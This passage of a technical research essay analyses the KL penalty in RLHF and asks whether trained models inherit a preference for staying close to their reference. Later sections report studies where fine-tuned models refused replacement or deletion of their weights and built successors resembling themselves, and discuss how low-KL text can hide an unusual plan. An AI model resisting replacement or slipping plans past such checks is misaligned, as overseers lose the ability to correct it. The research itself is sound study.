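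Brekelmans and colleagues also found that this account depends on a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. A KL penalty toward a uniform reference and a plain entropy bonus differ only by a constant, so they rank all policies identically. But with the plain bonus, the opponent's best reply never lowers a reward, so it is odd to describe the policy as guarding against that opponent. The equivalence holds for any KL penalty, whatever the designers' reasons for using it, so it can't be evidence that a particular designer or model is worried about faulty rewards.

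### Paying for information or deliberation

Another account treats KL as the price of working out what to do. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, imagine a decision-maker that starts with habitual probabilities and can change them at a cost. They derive the cost from three assumptions:

- The cost of narrowing the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were.
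- Narrowing in two stages costs the same as narrowing all at once.
- Less probable results cost more.

The only formula that fits is a penalty of −β · ln p for narrowing down to something that had probability p. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the penalty for ruling out A is ln(1/0.30), or 1.20, and then choosing C over B adds ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79. The total is 3.00, the same as going straight to C. Their physical analogy is a gas molecule in a box, where pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the volume at a constant temperature takes work proportional to −ln p.

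With this cost, the decision-maker maximizes expected utility minus β · KL from its habits, and its best choice is again the tilted reference. Ortega and Braun also calculate what the whole situation is worth to it:

V = β · ln Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

They call V the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that would be just as good as facing the choice. In the example with β = 1, V is 0.56. As β approaches zero, deliberation becomes effortless and V rises to 2, the reward of the best answer. As β grows very large, deliberation requires much more effort and V falls to 0.35, the reward from habit alone. On this account, the decision-maker would always choose C if thinking took no effort, so closeness to the reference has no value in itself.

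This account is weakest in linking the KL penalty to real computation. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), which proposes the same framework, leaves the relation to computing time and memory for future work. The link seems poor for a finished language model, which performs the same calculations to produce a token whether or not its probabilities match the reference. Moving away from the reference therefore neither adds nor saves computation at that point. The account suits training better, since changing a model takes work, although KL does not measure that work directly.

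Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* derives a similar formula in economics. It considers someone who is unsure how good several options are and can study them before choosing, but gives up β units of payoff for each unit of information gathered. The best strategy is to choose option i with probability proportional to P_i · exp(v_i/β), where v_i is the option's true payoff and P_i is how often the person would choose it on average, before learning anything about the particular case.

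P_i takes the place of the reference, but it comes from the person's own best strategy and changes if the range of likely payoffs changes. The reference in RLHF is an earlier model that stays the same however the rewards are distributed. The exponential form depends on measuring the cost of information by Shannon entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other cost measures can produce many other patterns of choice. It also establishes a general equivalence between models of costly information and models in which people's tastes vary at random, so we cannot tell from choice probabilities alone which explanation is correct.

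### Randomizing on purpose

People sometimes choose randomly when they could have picked the same option every time. In *Deliberately Stochastic* (2019), the economists Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues treat this randomness as deliberate. In their model, a person ranks whole lotteries and picks the best mixture of the available options. The penalized objective fits this pattern, with J(π) as the value of a mixture.

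They also study a cautious person who is unsure which of several utility functions to use. For each function u, this person asks what guaranteed amount would be as good as the lottery p, and then values the lottery at the lowest answer:

V(p) = min over u of u⁻¹(E_p[u])

A mixture can protect this person against being wrong about any one utility function. This resembles the game against an opponent, which also uses the worst case over a set of possible values. Neither the general pattern nor the cautious version explains why the ideal mixture should depend on how an earlier model behaved, so using that model as the reference needs a separate justification.

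It is also doubtful that a language model randomizes deliberately. The model outputs probabilities, and a separate program draws a token from them. A user can set that program to always take the most likely token. In the three-answer example, the best policy at β = 1 would then always answer A. Its penalized score would fall from 0.56 to −0.36, below the reference policy's 0.35, although the model had not changed.

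### Money pumps and replanning

A standard argument for obeying the axioms of expected utility is that other people could exploit anyone who breaks them. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. A trader could charge this person a cent for each swap and repeat the cycle forever, a scheme called a money pump. The penalized objective gives each policy a single number, so its ranking of policies has no such cycles.

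Violating independence might expose the decision-maker to a subtler money pump. In the original example, where red and blue earn the same reward, it prefers a coin toss (worth r) to a certain answer (worth r − 0.69). Suppose it tosses the coin and gets red. If it now compares "certainly red" with "toss again", it seems willing to give up as much as 0.69 in reward for another toss, and to do the same after that one.

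This pump fails because it charges the decision-maker for a choice that is already behind it. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each step:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ Σ_t KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t) ) ]

Here s_t is the prompt plus everything written before step t. This is the chain rule. The coin toss matched the reference, so it added no penalty, and no penalty remains once red has come up. Keeping red is worth r and paying 0.1 for a new toss is worth r − 0.1, so the decision-maker has no reason to pay.

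The same reasoning applies to longer plans. After any partial response, later choices can affect only the expected reward minus β times the KL of the remaining steps. A decision-maker planning again from that point would use the same objective, so a plan that was best at the start remains best at every point it can reach.

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, use this step-by-step structure to train language models, with results about as good as PPO's on the training objective. Let Q(s, a) be the highest penalized score still achievable after writing token a in context s. The best policy at each step is then

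π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), where V(s) = β · ln Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β)

V(s) is the certainty equivalent from the previous account, now calculated at every step. Replanning doesn't change the best plan. Suppose the model in the three-answer example first decides whether to give A, and if not, chooses between B and C. At β = 1, the best plan rejects A 60% of the time and then gives B with probability 0.65 and C with probability 0.35. The overall probabilities of A, B and C are therefore still 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. A decision-maker that plans again after rejecting A also gets 0.65 for B and 0.35 for C.

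This consistency holds only if β and the reference stay the same throughout. If the decision-maker rejected A and then adopted its current plan as a new reference, it would change the remaining probabilities to 0.40 for B and 0.60 for C. Anyone who knew it would switch references could predict that it would abandon its plan. The calculation must also include the effect of early tokens on later KL, which Tang and Munos showed that some training code omits.

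Consistent planning doesn't prevent every kind of exploitation. Suppose a trader repeatedly offers a worthless swap for a fee of 0.1, and the reference accepts half of the offers. At β = 1, the best policy still accepts 47.5% of them. Refusing every time would save an average of 0.05 per offer compared with the reference but add a KL penalty of 0.69. The losses are worth accepting under the penalized objective, so the decision-maker never has a reason to change its plan. But it keeps losing money, because the penalty preserves the reference's bad behavior along with the good. Consistency also doesn't help if the reward itself is wrong, since the decision-maker will then stick to a bad plan.

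### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a proposed alternative to an agent that maximizes its reward. It starts with a distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, ranks the actions by reward, and picks at random from the top fraction q. This makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was originally, or ten times as likely if q = 0.1.

This cap limits harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If every action does some unknown, non-negative amount of damage, the quantilizer's average damage is at most 1/q times that of the safe distribution. A limit on KL does not guarantee this, for the same reason that it fails against the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues studied. If the reference takes an action one time in a million and the action does a million units of damage, the average damage is 1. Raising the action's probability to 1% adds only about 0.08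 nats of KL but raises the average damage to 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would keep the average damage at or below 10.

With a fixed β and a limited range of rewards, the tilted reference also caps how much more likely any response can become. The cap is exp(range/β) times the response's probability under the reference, where the range is the highest reward minus the lowest. For rewards between 0 and 1, that factor is about 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The coefficients that developers commonly use therefore allow far larger increases than a cautious quantilizer would.

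The tilted reference, however, earns more reward than a quantilizer with the same KL. In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, for an average reward of 0.70 and a KL of 0.19 nats. A tilted reference at the same KL earns 0.75, but makes C almost four times as likely as the untilted reference did.

Quantilizers also treat outcomes and policies differently, ranking actions by reward alone and restricting which policies are allowed. In the red and blue example with q = 0.5, always answering red is allowed and is exactly as good as tossing a coin. The quantilizer randomizes when the cap requires it and has no preference for variety.

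The cap applies to a whole plan, so if an agent quantilizes separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1, a sequence of actions can become up to ten billion times as likely. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the original distribution, and Cohen and colleagues' argument that imitators may give real probability to things people would never do applies here.

### Similar words, different effects

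In language-model training, the KL penalty compares probabilities of text, so two policies can be close by this measure even when their outputs have very different effects. Suppose an agent with access to a company's servers must answer yes or no to a request to delete the only backup, and the reference model answers yes half the time. Raising this to 99% adds 0.64 nats of KL, and the same change would add the same amount if the request were to use a blue font.

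But harmless changes can incur a very large penalty. If a model rewrites a 200-token reply in an unusual style, and each token is on average ten times as likely under the new policy as under the reference, the KL is about 460 nats. That is more than 700 times the penalty for almost always deleting the backup, even if the two versions mean the same thing.

If the world responds to a given text in the same way whichever model wrote it, the KL between the fine-tuned and reference models' distributions of effects cannot exceed the KL between their distributions of text. A small KL on text therefore rules out large changes in how often common effects occur, but it does not account for how much each effect matters. Measuring KL on effects instead would stop the penalty from counting harmless rewording, but it still would not account for how much each effect matters.

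The chain rule also explains how natural-sounding text can carry out an unusual plan. If the reference would choose a certain plan one time in a thousand, always choosing it adds about 6.9 nats of KL. After that, the policy can write what the reference would write if it had chosen the same plan, so almost every sentence looks ordinary in its context and continuing adds little or no KL, as with the silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment.

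## Whether the deployed model inherits the penalty as a preference

A model trained under a KL penalty might come to prefer staying close to its reference model, and keep that preference in ordinary use, where no program computes the penalty. The argument that this happens has three premises:

1. Training favors policies that score well on reward minus penalty.
2. Networks trained this way come to pursue whatever raised their score.
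3. The penalty was part of the score.

No published experiment appears to test the conclusion directly. The available evidence bears on the premises or on other explanations of why trained models stay close to where they started.

### Training scores probabilities, not motives

Training favors policies with a high penalized score almost by construction. Each update moves the policy toward a higher score, at least on average, and the tilted reference is the only policy with the highest score. Real runs stop short of that optimum, and some training code uses the wrong gradient, but a large enough penalty with the right gradient keeps policies nearer to the reference.

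However, the score depends only on the policy's probabilities on the training prompts. A network that has merely changed little can get the same score as one with a general disposition to answer as the reference model would, so something other than the score must determine which one training produces.

Fine-tuning probably produces a network that has changed little rather than one that prefers to stay close to the reference, because the first is easier to learn. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the penalty starts at zero and the network needs no new machinery to stay close. To prefer closeness, it would have to predict the reference's output and use that prediction to choose its own. Smaller changes to the weights could score just as well on the training prompts.

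The best reply is that the policy already has most of what it would need to estimate how the reference model would answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the internal features of language models generally represent similar concepts before and after fine-tuning, so a tuned model may still hold a lot of usable knowledge about how its reference answers. A single rule, such as answering as before unless there is a reason not to, might also limit drift more compactly than thousands of separate corrections, though nobody has shown that networks learn such a rule.

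### Whether networks pursue what raised their score

Some evidence suggests that training gives rewarded behavior a special status inside a network. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an internal signal in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model is on course to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a model guesses a hidden rule, such as "include a dash," and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They subtracted the network's activity just before the text satisfied the rule from its activity just after, and called the resulting direction the value axis. When they increased the network's activity along this axis, the model became more confident and less likely to correct itself on mathematics problems.

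The experimenters then used DPO to train 50 models, each to pick a particular word from a list. The preferred word had the highest value on the list in 21% of trials before training and 36.2% after. The effect extended to ordinary sentences containing the word. When the models had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote code with fewer explanatory comments, as they did when the experimenters raised the value directly.

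This only partly supports the premise. The value rose when the model wrote the word but not when the word appeared in the user's prompt, and raising an option's value in the prompt did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the signal as confidence in the model's own course rather than attraction to the word.

Researchers disagree about whether reward becomes a trained system's goal. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts two views. Alex Turner argues that reward becomes the goal only under conditions too narrow to apply to future systems, while the writer Gwern thinks it does so for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. On Turner's account, reward changes the network by strengthening the computations that came before it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin gets better at recognizing and moving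 trash, but it need not represent the reward. Selecting for high reward selects equally for everything that always accompanies it in training, so selection alone does not make reward the goal.

Turner's objection is stronger for a KL penalty than for most rewards. A reward usually correlates with something the model can detect, such as code that passes its tests. The penalty is calculated using the reference model's probabilities, and the policy receives neither those probabilities nor the result as input. Low-penalty responses also have no topic or style in common across prompts; they are the ones the reference model would have been about as likely as the policy to produce.

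Language models have one route to such a goal that the robot lacks, because the text they are trained on before fine-tuning covers reinforcement learning and probably KL penalties. A reasoning model could write that it should answer as its reference model would, and training could reinforce the habit if the answers that followed had lower penalties. But the reference model would hardly ever write such a sentence. If it does so one time in a billion, always writing the sentence adds 20.7 nats to the penalty, and the answer would have to lower the penalty by at least as much to make up for it. The penalty applies only to text, so a computation that never appears in the text would avoid this increase.

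Even a model that pursued its training score might stay close to the reference model only to avoid the penalty, rather than valuing closeness for its own sake. It would then have no reason to stay close in ordinary use if it knew no penalty applied there. The penalty also includes an entropy term, which no ranking of responses can reproduce. To inherit the whole penalty, a model would have to care how likely its other possible responses were, as well as what it wrote.

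### Whether the penalty was part of the score

For RLHF in the style of Ziegler and colleagues, the premise is literally true, because the program subtracted the penalty from every reward.

The argument that a deployed model inherits the KL penalty as a preference assumes that the penalty shaped its training. For many recent models, this assumption is false or nearly so. DAPO and TMAX used no reference penalty. R1-Zero's penalty was tiny, and training used 26 different references, so it is unclear which one the model would prefer to stay close to. Some training code includes a penalty whose average gradient is zero. The argument therefore applies mainly to models trained against a fixed reference with a substantial penalty coefficient β.

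### Why response probabilities cannot settle the question

It might seem possible to check for an inherited preference by measuring how a model answers and comparing it with the reference. This does not work, because every policy is the best one for some penalized objective. Take any policy π and any reference that both give every response some probability, choose any β above zero, and define the reward as

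r(y) = β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

This is the implicit reward from DPO. Substituting it into the penalized objective gives the score of any policy q:

E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref) = −β · KL(q ‖ π)

The right-hand side is at most zero, and is zero only when q equals π. So π is the only optimum, regardless of the initial choice of reference and β.

In the three-answer example, the RLHF optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Each row of the table describes an objective for which exactly this policy is best. The lowest reward in each row is set to zero, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

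| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | β | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.001 | 0, 0.001, 0.002 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.64, 0.61, 0 |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 1 | 3.28, 1.64, 0 |

In the first row, the reward favors C and the reference pulls the policy toward A. In the last row, these directions are reversed. The probabilities also fit a model with no preference among the options, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are equal and there is no penalty.

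Language models meet the condition that every response has some probability, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model is unlikely to produce.

Training records would show the actual reference and β, but only for the objective that the training program optimized. Asking the model more questions doesn't solve the problem, because the same construction works for every prompt, including prompts about the model's own future. The evidence has to come from comparing models that were trained differently, and from testing whether a preference for staying close to the reference explains their choices across many situations more simply than the alternatives do.

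### Closeness as habit

The simplest alternative to a preference is that the finished model stays close to its starting point because training changed only some of its behavior. *RL's Razor* found that models stay fairly close to their starting point even when trained without a KL penalty, so closeness alone does not show that a penalty gave the model a preference.

Other experiments show how strongly pretraining shapes a model's later behavior. *Echo Chamber* (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data, including sets of instructions with recognizable formats, and then applied reinforcement learning. The models converged on one format from the mixture, usually the one in which they were already most accurate. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varied the starting model's distribution in a simplified setting and found that the choice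 of distribution strongly affected the outcome of reinforcement learning.

Reusing old behavior in this way can still produce a large KL. If a model used the dominant format for 10% of its responses before training and for all of them afterward, this change alone adds 2.3 nats. A model that preferred a low KL would tend to keep its original mixture of formats, but these models kept one format and dropped the rest.

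Habit also explains why fine-tuned chat models can resemble their pretrained versions outside conversations. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a plain-text request for a poem about cats, without the usual conversation markers. The model treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. Fine-tuning had concentrated on the assistant's side of conversations, so there was little reason for this behavior to change.

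### Closeness as prediction

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a more specific alternative, the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. A pretrained model predicts how a text will continue. Under this hypothesis, a model fine-tuned with human feedback still does this, but as if it had learned that the text meets some condition, such as having a helpful author. It can stay close to the reference without valuing closeness, or anything else, because it predicts what the reference would predict given that condition.

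The hypothesis builds on Korbak and colleagues' result that the optimum of the penalized objective is a Bayesian update of the reference. If that holds in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to keep the model a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest how to make the reward correspond to a clear condition. People estimate the probability that a response has the desired property, and the reward is the log of that probability. At β = 1, the optimal policy is then exactly the reference conditioned on the property.

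They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. A model that predicts people must contain a mechanism for working out how a person would pursue a goal. Reinforcement learning might repurpose that mechanism to choose the model's own actions, and discard the rest of the prediction. Or the condition might be so complicated that a simple goal, plus the ability to work out what earns reward, is easier to learn. A KL penalty, or mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning, could help prevent the repurposing by making the model keep its general ability to predict.

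The penalties used in practice may be too weak for this. In a comment on the forum post *Interactions with other approaches* by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, a reader suggested that typical training might resemble a Bayesian update in which each example had occurred 50 times. That corresponds to β = 0.02, if β = 1 counts each example once. Fine-tuned models also often settle on a few high-scoring responses, which an exact Bayesian update with moderate evidence would not cause. Hubinger and colleagues take this as a hint of other, less visible differences from such an update.

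More recent evidence also suggests that conditioning does not fully explain fine-tuning, and Marks and colleagues think that treating fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong. In one of their experiments, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task, with heads meaning a probability problem about dice and tails meaning a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

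This is a clear case of a preference appearing where training had probably not rewarded it, since the model was completing the user's words rather than its own. But the preference was for a task, and it moved the model away from its pretrained version, by about 0.63 nats if the pretrained model gave even odds here. Nobody has reported a similar result for a preference for staying close to a reference model. The experiment does not rule out a weak preference of that kind that the task preference outweighed. It also compared the model with its pretrained version, which may not have been the reference in any penalty.

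### Models that revert toward earlier behavior

Experiments with further fine-tuning come closest to showing a pull toward an earlier model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this pull "elasticity", by analogy with a spring.

"Language Models Resist Alignment" fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved three versions of each model during training. It then trained earlier versions on responses from later ones, and later versions on responses from earlier ones. The training loss was lower for the later versions in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. The paper concludes that models tend to keep their original distribution. But the loss also depends on how predictable the target text is. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable text, training later versions on it would give a lower loss even if models had no tendency to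 return to their original distribution.

In a second experiment, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started out better, but got worse faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then leveled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

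The explanation treats a model as a compressed record of all its training data. Training on a small amount of new data then worsens the compression of the fine-tuning data much more than that of the pretraining data, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, the behavior learned in fine-tuning deteriorates about 1,000 times as fast as the behavior learned in pretraining, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model learns all the datasets together, while real training goes through them in order.

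The model makes no choice in Ji and colleagues' experiments, although they write that models "resist" alignment, which could suggest a preference. The training program picks the examples and changes the weights, and the theory explains the result by the amounts of data, without any KL penalty. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that the training examples that cause the most reversion are those that produce large gradients because they differ most from the aligned model's predictions. This also points to the mechanics of learning rather than a preference.

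The pull is also toward a different model, the pretrained one, while the reference in RLHF is usually a model that has already had some fine-tuning. In a follow-up experiment, researchers could use this difference by taking a model trained by RLHF with a KL penalty, training it further on a small amount of unrelated data, and tracking its distance from both the reference and the pretrained model. Elasticity predicts that the model will move past the reference toward its pretrained behavior. If a preference for the reference could somehow affect the model's learning, the model should stop near the reference instead.

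Ji and colleagues' main experiments did not compare models trained with and without a KL penalty. Sabbaghi and colleagues used one in their safety training, but their models still drifted during later fine-tuning without it. If the models had learned a preference for staying close to the reference model, it was either too weak to prevent this drift or had no way to influence the later training.

### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

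The most useful experiment would train models from the same starting point, with the same data and rewards, and give only some of them a KL penalty. Since the penalty also reduces drift, researchers would stop the unpenalized runs when they reach the same KL as the penalized runs and a similar reward. Otherwise, a difference in the models' choices could come from the amount of drift rather than from training under a penalty. A third group could train with a penalty toward a different reference. If the penalty instills a preference, these models should favor closeness to their own reference rather than to the model they started from.

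Closeness to the reference model on unfamiliar prompts would be weak evidence of a preference, because habit could also produce it. In a better test, researchers would truthfully tell each model how its reference answers a new kind of question, using cases where the two answers differ and neither is more correct. A model that prefers closeness should move toward the reference's answer. Because many models are suggestible, researchers should also tell them how an unrelated model answers and compare how far they move in each case.

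Researchers could also let a model choose its own sampling settings. Decoding-time realignment has a suitable parameter, λ. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the tuned model, and values above 1 exaggerate the effect of tuning. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the settings compare as follows.

| λ | Average reward | KL from reference | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
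| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.27 |

A model that cared only about reward would choose the highest setting available, and one that cared only about closeness to the reference model would choose 0. A model that had inherited the whole penalized objective would choose 1. A model with only a habit would have no preference among the settings, and might repeat common advice about sampling settings from its training text. A conditioned predictor would choose whatever the author it is predicting would choose. Matched models are necessary here too, since a model might choose 1 only because it is the default.

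The method of Jiang and colleagues could show whether models trained with a penalty have higher internal value after writing text typical of their reference model than matched models trained without one. Such a difference would be more direct evidence of confidence than of preference, but it would be the first sign that the penalty had this kind of lasting effect.

### A model that designs its successor

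The difference between these explanations matters most if a model helps design its replacement. For example, it might write the training recipe and have to decide whether to train the new model with a KL penalty toward the original reference model.

If closeness is only a habit, the model has no reason to include the penalty when it writes a successor's training recipe. The recipe will follow the model's instructions and the recipes it has read about, many of which have no penalty. The successor may still resemble the old model if developers start it from the same weights or train it on the old model's outputs. A conditioned predictor would write the recipe it predicts the author would write. Hubinger and colleagues raise a related worry that a predictor searching for useful algorithms could create a misaligned system. An aligned agent would avoid doing so because the result would be bad,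 but a predictor only outputs predictions.

A model that treats staying close to the reference model as a means to an end will keep the limit on divergence as long as it serves that end. For example, if the model stays close to guard against errors in a learned reward, it might drop the limit once a reliable checker is available. If it stayed close only to avoid a penalty in its own training, it has no reason to impose one on its successor.

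Whether the limit survives as a terminal preference depends on what exactly the model prefers. The penalty in training applies to the policy's own text. Suppose a model inherits exactly that penalty, with β = 1, and its reward is the total reward that its successor will earn on the three-answer problem. A successor with the limit earns 0.81 per prompt on average, and one without it earns 2. If the reference would write a recipe without the limit only one time in a million, a model that always writes one incurs a single penalty of 13.8 nats. Dropping the limit gains 1.19 per prompt, which outweighs that penalty after 12 prompts, so a model that inherited the penalty exactly would remove it from its successor.

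The model would keep the limit only if it cared that whichever model does the work stays close to the original reference. It would then judge the successor by the successor's penalized score, which is 0.56 per prompt with the limit and −1.0 without it. Training would have had to produce this broader preference from a penalty that applied only to the model's own responses.

A preference for staying close to one's immediate predecessor would protect even less, because the reference would move with every generation, as in a trust-region method. Models can drift from the original even if every generation is compared with the same imitation of it. Cohen and colleagues prove that two policies can both be close to a third while the KL between them is infinite. If the original never deletes backups but the imitation does so one time in a thousand, the original's KL from the imitation is only 0.001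 nats. A successor identical to the imitation has zero KL from the imitation but infinite KL from the original.

Some recent experiments look at what models choose for their successors. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models to identify with different things, such as their weights, their current running process or their preferences. They trained the models on statements about what the model is, and filtered out any that expressed a preference, an intention or a value judgment.

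The models nevertheless became more protective of what they had learned to identify with. When a maintainer proposed to replace the weights and delete every copy, models that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than before. Models that identified with their preferences refused 24 points more often when the proposal was to replace those preferences. The refusal rate fell in 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal concerned something else, so the models had not become more resistant to change in general. When Hao and Ho gave the models control over a successor, the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

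These results make inheritance somewhat more plausible, since fine-tuning changed the models' choices about replacement, a topic absent from the training data. But the change came from training on explicit statements about identity, which a KL penalty doesn't contain. The models were also answering questions about hypothetical scenarios, and may act differently when they actually control a successor's training.

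The results also show that a test for inheritance could easily mislead, because a model that prefers a successor like itself may be protecting its current preferences rather than its resemblance to an older reference. Marks and colleagues expect this kind of side effect, since a model that prefers not to answer harmful requests may also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. A fair test would offer the model successors that are equally good at the task and equally similar to the current model, but at different distances from the reference. It would also use matched models trained on the same descriptions of themselves, because a sentence in the training data about staying close to an earlier version might have more effect than the penalty.
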